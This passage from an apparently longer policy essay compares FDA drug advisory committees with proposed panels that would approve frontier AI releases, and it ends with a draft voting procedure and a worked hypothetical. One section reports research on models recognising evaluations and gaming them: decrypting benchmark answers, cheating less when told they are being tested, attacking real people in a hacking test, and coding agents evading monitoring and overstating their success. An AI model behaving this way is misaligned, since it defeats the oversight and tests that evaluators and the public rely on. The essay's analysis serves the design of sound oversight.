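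The FRONTIER Act would probably allow many of the same redactions, since it protects trade secrets. But officials could read the full report and decide whether a redaction went too far, whereas under the voluntary agreement Anthropic decides what to withhold from the public.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges had rejected the comparison a month before the company announced its terms, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). He argued that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and that the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The criticism about authority is hard to answer, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.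 The social ties are a weaker objection, because the FDA also lets some people with apparent conflicts take part, and hardly anyone can test these models well without knowing the people who build them.

OpenAI's four evaluators each work within their own agreed scope, so they may not all assess the same question. If one studies deception and another studies the model's internal workings, neither is checking the other's conclusion. METR works with both companies, which lets it compare their practices, but a flaw in its methods could mislead the public about both.

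## What drug panels can and cannot teach AI panels

The rules of an FDA committee specify more than any arrangement for judging AI models in Europe or the United States. The table compares four of the cases, and its last column describes a bill that Congress has not passed. The table omits the panel that OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed on, because the companies never named its members or explained how the members would vote.

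| | FDA committee | Federal Reserve rate-setters | EU scientific panel | FRONTIER Act verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits | Usually nine standing members, plus temporary ones | Up to 19 discuss, 12 vote | 60 experts | One private organisation, which the developer picks |
| Question | Whatever the agency asks | Where to set interest rates | Whether to warn the AI Office about a model | Whether protection against catastrophe is adequate |
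| Voting order | Simultaneous | Under Greenspan, the chair spoke first | Not public | No vote |
| Threshold | Majority of those present | Majority | 31 of 60 | One person signs |
| What the public sees | Papers, transcript, named votes | Transcript after five years | Opinions, perhaps without a count | The report, with redactions |
| Who can override | The FDA | Nobody | The AI Office | Commerce Department officials |
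| Do outcomes reveal mistakes? | Some wrongful approvals | Partly, since much else moves the economy | No alert reported by late November | Untested |

The FDA's committees are the only bodies judging products that have anything like a record of their mistakes, and that record consists mostly of drugs they should have opposed. The more closely an AI model resembles a drug, the more an AI panel can borrow from these committees.

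### Where drug-style approval fits AI badly

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether to approve or veto it. The two powers support each other, because a company tests more carefully when the agency can refuse its product and when the company has other products that will need approval.

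Drug regulation relies on conditions that people rarely notice. The agency knows what the product is and who makes it, can see when a trial is under way, and has a good idea of what might go wrong.

An approved molecule stays the same, but a customer can retrain an AI model or connect it to software that lets it act on its own. Either change may alter the risk, so the regulator has to decide which changes make a new product. Such changes can also make it harder to learn from use after release. A regulator can combine the experiences of thousands of patients who took the same drug, but reports about a hundred modified versions of a model may not describe the same thing. A drug that fails its trials harms nobody if it is never released, but a thief could take an unreleased model and use it, so a regulator might want a say before training begins.

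Carpenter and Ezell think the uncertainty about harm is a still greater obstacle. Doctors have measured liver damage from drugs for decades, but AI regulators may lack probabilities even for the disasters they can list, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Testers look for the dangers they can imagine. Before 2008, for example, the authorities ran stress tests on financial institutions, but no scenario included a severe enough fall in house prices. But Carpenter and Ezell also warn against imposing the strictest rule whenever somebody can imagine a horrific outcome.

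The third difficulty is that the harm can spread across borders. A strict panel in one country only partly protects people there if developers elsewhere release similar models, so international agreement matters more than it does for drugs.

None of this makes approval impossible. Training the most advanced models is so expensive that there may never be many developers to watch, and it requires large data centres whose owners can see it happening. Drug regulation also grew in stages. A 1906 American law let officials inspect drugs and remove them from sale, review before sale began in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. AI regulators could start with registration and incident reports and learn from them. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that gradual learning is little help if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

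AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) proposes FDA-style review for particular applications, where reviewers can check whether a product does its job safely. It expresses doubt that anyone could list in advance the possible harms of the general models those applications are built on. A release panel has to judge those models anyway, but it can assess one danger at a time.

### The case against approval before release

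In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering a rule requiring advanced AI models to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. The White House soon backed away from the idea, but his remark prompted some good arguments against it.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* starts with propranolol, a heart drug. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials are blamed when an approved drug hurts someone, but not when patients die waiting for one. Delaying an AI model could do wider damage, since hospitals, drug researchers and people defending computer networks would have to wait for it. The article adds that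 big companies can survive a long review but start-ups can't, and that requiring permission before software can produce text looks like censorship.

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro (2026) expects politics to take over the approval process. He asks how Anthropic's existing dispute with the Pentagon would have gone if the government could have held up all of the company's releases. He also points out that foreign developers would keep publishing models that anyone can download.

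The argument about delay is the strongest of these because it describes a real bias in drug panels. As the first section noted, nobody keeps a record of wrongful refusals. But the argument supports giving more weight to the harm refusals can cause, which a panel can do without giving up the power to refuse. The article's comparison of drugs that take 10 to 15 years with models that last 10 to 15 months is also weaker than it seems, because those years run from a drug's discovery to its registration, and the committee meeting takes only a day.

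A deadline would limit the delay, but testers might miss it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a proposal that would let a developer release its model if government testers had not finished in time. Under that rule, an understaffed agency would let through any model it could not finish testing by the deadline.

Castro's point about foreign models is right when an equally capable model is already free to download, because a refusal then prevents little harm. The point is much weaker for a model that is well ahead of the rest. A panel should therefore see how the model compares with what attackers already have. The FRONTIER Act would exempt start-ups, since it covers only companies with billions of dollars in revenue.

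AI Now Institute makes the best case for requiring approval before release. It argues that drug companies learned how their products worked because they could not sell them without evidence, and that the FDA's power over a company is greatest just before the product goes on sale. Politics has also affected AI releases without a formal approval requirement. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, points out that the government suspended Fable and reportedly asked OpenAI to delay a model, without public standards in either case.

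A Lawfare podcast in May discussed why the executive branch lacks clear authority to make AI vetting compulsory. A binding panel would therefore probably need an act of Congress, and the courts might still object to it on free-speech grounds. An advisory panel would be easier to defend.

### When the product recognises the test

Unlike drugs, AI models can increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and this affects what they do. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models' recognition of tests rose from almost none to near American levels within a few months.

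How often a model recognises a test matters less to a panel than how it behaves when it does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs when put in a situation that tempted it to, but in only 7 per cent after one added line told it that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but an effect of that size would ruin a safety test. If a model cheated 34 per cent of the time in both tests and real use, it would complete ten test runs without cheating less than 2 per cent of the time, so ten honest runs would be strong evidence against a cheating rate that high. If the same model cheated only 7 per cent of the time when it knew it was being tested, it would complete ten honest runs 48 per cent of the time,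 and the panel would learn very little from them about its behaviour in real use.

OpenAI found the opposite problem in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured made a large one. Its behaviour improved when the description was correct and got worse when it was wrong. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line hinted at what was being measured.

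A test may make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, so a panel can't correct for this with a fixed safety margin. It would need an estimate of how awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour, which developers don't always provide. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported that this awareness had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour had changed. A panel could require developers to provide that estimate.

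An AI panel should also be slow to excuse a model's bad behaviour in a test just because the model thought nothing was real. During a hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute in July, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, whatever the model believed.

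### Secret evidence, short-lived products and what carries over

Anyone can read the briefing documents for an FDA meeting. In *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, which discusses an early draft of the June order, Görgen (2026) contrasts this with tests by intelligence agencies, which cannot publish them. Even the civilian testing centre deleted the details of its agreements with three developers from its website within days of announcing them in May. Panel members could get security clearances and read such results, but other scientists could not then point out what the panel had missed, as critics did with aducanumab.

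A verdict on a model also goes out of date quickly. When peralice added the same line for Claude Fable 5.1, its cheating rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. A panel that had approved the older version would have known little about how much to trust tests of the newer one.

Findings about how people behave carry over best from drug panels to AI panels, because the behaviour has little to do with drugs. Members who hear earlier votes sometimes follow them, newcomers speak less freely when they expect publication, and advisers to a company tend to favour its product. Findings about accuracy carry over badly. For example, the finding that new boxed warnings fell after 2007 depends on an agency that watches the same product for years.

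AI panels also have two advantages over drug panels. First, an evaluator can often rerun a test in days, whereas a drug company needs years to repeat a trial, so an AI panel that doubts a result can adjourn and have it checked. Second, use of a model leaves detailed records. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely evaded monitoring in around 2 per cent of them and severely misrepresented their success in a similar share. That is well over a hundred cases of each, compared with the eleven drug withdrawals in the study of simultaneous voting. But the records are much less useful for judging the risk of a rare catastrophe.

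### A draft procedure

The procedure below is for a panel that advises a public authority on whether to permit a release.

1. Private estimates. Before any discussion, each member writes down the chance of severe harm within a year for every kind of release under consideration, with her reasons. Nobody sees the others' answers until all are in. Support for this is only theoretical. It follows from the models of herding, and studies of AI risk already collect estimates this way, but nobody has compared release panels with and without it.

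2. Discussion. The chair circulates the estimates without names and starts with the largest disagreement. Members question the developer and the evaluators, and can adjourn to order another test. Evidence that discussion helps is strong in the laboratory, where it improved groups' decisions under every voting rule, and weaker for real panels. There is no good evidence on exactly when to stop.

3. Simultaneous voting. Members submit their ballots on every question, with written reasons, before anyone learns a result. This rule has the strongest evidence from real panels, because two large studies found that unanimous votes became much rarer after the FDA adopted simultaneous voting. The evidence that decisions also improved is weak.

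4. Separate findings. The panel votes on whether the tests would have revealed the model's dangerous abilities and on whether the safeguards hold. The panel recommends release only if both pass. The support is theoretical, from the mathematics of combining judgments, though the FDA's panel on the blood-pressure catheter shows how much a single verdict can hide.

5. A threshold based on costs. Before it sees the evidence, the authority publishes how much worse a wrongful approval would be than a wrongful refusal for each kind of release, and works out how many votes each finding needs. Members vote for the answer they think more likely and leave the costs to the threshold. This too is theoretical, and it needs figures for members' accuracy that nobody has measured.

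6. Conflicts of interest. Nobody who sits on the developer's advisory board, works for the developer or owns its shares may vote. She can still answer questions, and someone without such a tie takes her seat. Other ties are declared by an official at the start, and members accept no money from the developer for a year afterwards. The evidence against advisory board members is suggestive but weak, since it rests on a small group and can't show that the tie caused the votes. The ban on later payments is untested.

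7. Delayed publication. The authority publishes the count and each member's signed reasons at once, apart from details that would help an attacker, and the transcript after two years. The evidence is weak. At the Federal Reserve, publicity seems to have discouraged open argument even with a five-year delay, and nobody has tried this combination.

8. Reasons for an override. The authority can decide against the panel if it answers the panel's findings in public. If it wants to rely on new evidence or a new argument, it has to ask the panel first. Aducanumab shows why, but a single case is weak evidence.

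9. Later scoring. An approval covers one version of the model. Staff compare members' estimates with what happened after three months and after a year, and a new version needs a new review. There is weak evidence that this would help. OpenAI once paused internal use of a model after a series of incidents and built new tests from the failures, and improving on those tests made the model safer in use. That shows the value of learning from outcomes, though the outcomes improved a model's behaviour and not a panel's judgment.

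### Nine members and one invented model

Suppose a developer has built Heron, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and wants to offer it to everyone through its own servers. The authority has decided that a wrongful approval would be ten times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and it starts from even odds that the release is safe. If the two findings are independent and equally likely to be true, each starts with about a 71 per cent chance, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about one half.

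One evaluator supplied the evidence on the tests and another supplied the evidence on the safeguards. As in the earlier shared-package example, each body of evidence is misleading one time in ten. Members are right 75 per cent of the time when the evidence is sound and 25 per cent when it is misleading. Six votes of nine on each finding would give odds of 7.9 to 1 that both findings are true, which is too low. Seven votes on each would give odds of 10.2 to 1, so the authority requires seven. Six would have been enough if the members' errors were independent and each member were right 70 per cent of the time.

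Before the discussion, eight members put the chance of severe harm at 6 per cent or less. The ninth, a malware analyst, says 40 per cent. She explains that the evaluator never connected Heron to a tool that criminals commonly use to turn software flaws into working attacks. She persuades some of her colleagues.

| Member | First estimate | Final estimate | Tests adequate | Safeguards hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
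| Malware analyst | 40% | 35% | no | yes |
| Network defender | 3% | 15% | no | yes |
| Model evaluator | 5% | 12% | no | yes |
| Fraud investigator | 6% | 11% | yes | no |
| Power-grid engineer | 4% | 5% | yes | yes |
| Cryptographer | 2% | 4% | yes | yes |
| Statistician | 3% | 4% | yes | yes |
| Software maintainer | 2% | 3% | yes | yes |
| Economist | 1% | 2% | yes | yes |

The safeguards pass by eight votes to one, but the tests get only six votes and fail, so the panel advises against general release. Under other rules, the same members would have reached different answers. If releasing a system that causes severe harm is ten times as bad as withholding a safe one, the highest acceptable chance of severe harm is 1/11, or 9.1 per cent.

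| Rule | Result | General release |
|---|---|---|
| Seven votes on each finding (the draft) | 6 and 8 | no |
| Two thirds on each finding | 6 and 8 | yes |
| Simple majority on the release itself | 5 to 4 | yes |
| Median of final estimates | 5% | yes |
| Mean of final estimates | 10.1% | no |
| Mean of first estimates, with no discussion | 7.3% | yes |

The vote on the release itself assumes that members support it only if they accept both findings.

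The conflict rule could have been just as decisive. Suppose the network defender had replaced a member of the developer's advisory board. If that member had kept the seat and voted yes twice, the tests would have passed by 7 to 2, and the panel would have supported general release.

The authority's view of delay could also change the number of votes needed. If the critics of pre-approval had convinced it that a wrongful refusal does 50% more damage than it had assumed, the cost ratio would have fallen from 10 to 6.7. Six votes on each finding would then have been enough, even though the members would have read the same evidence and voted the same way.

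Under the draft, the developer can still release Heron to a few vetted security firms. The authority considers a wrongful approval of such a release only twice as bad as a wrongful refusal, which lowers the threshold to five votes on each finding, and Heron meets it. The authority's ratio for publishing the weights is 100, so no vote could have justified that request if the developer had made it. Even if all nine members accepted both findings, the odds would be only 10.6 to 1, because the two bodies of evidence are not reliable enough. A second, independent evaluation for each finding, as good as the first and in agreement with it, would raise the odds to at most about 98 to 1, just under the 100 to 1 required.

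The developer can also see from the separate findings that someone should next test Heron with the missing tool. Before that test, the staff ask each member how likely it is to reveal a dangerous ability that the first one missed. The malware analyst says 60 per cent and the economist 5 per cent. If the test finds such an ability, the staff can score each member by squaring the gap between her estimate and 100 per cent, which gives 0.16 for the analyst and 0.90 for the economist, where lower is better. One score is little evidence of how well either member forecasts, but the staff can collect many. They cannot score the members' estimates for general release while Heron stays restricted, because nobody will find out what a general release would have done.
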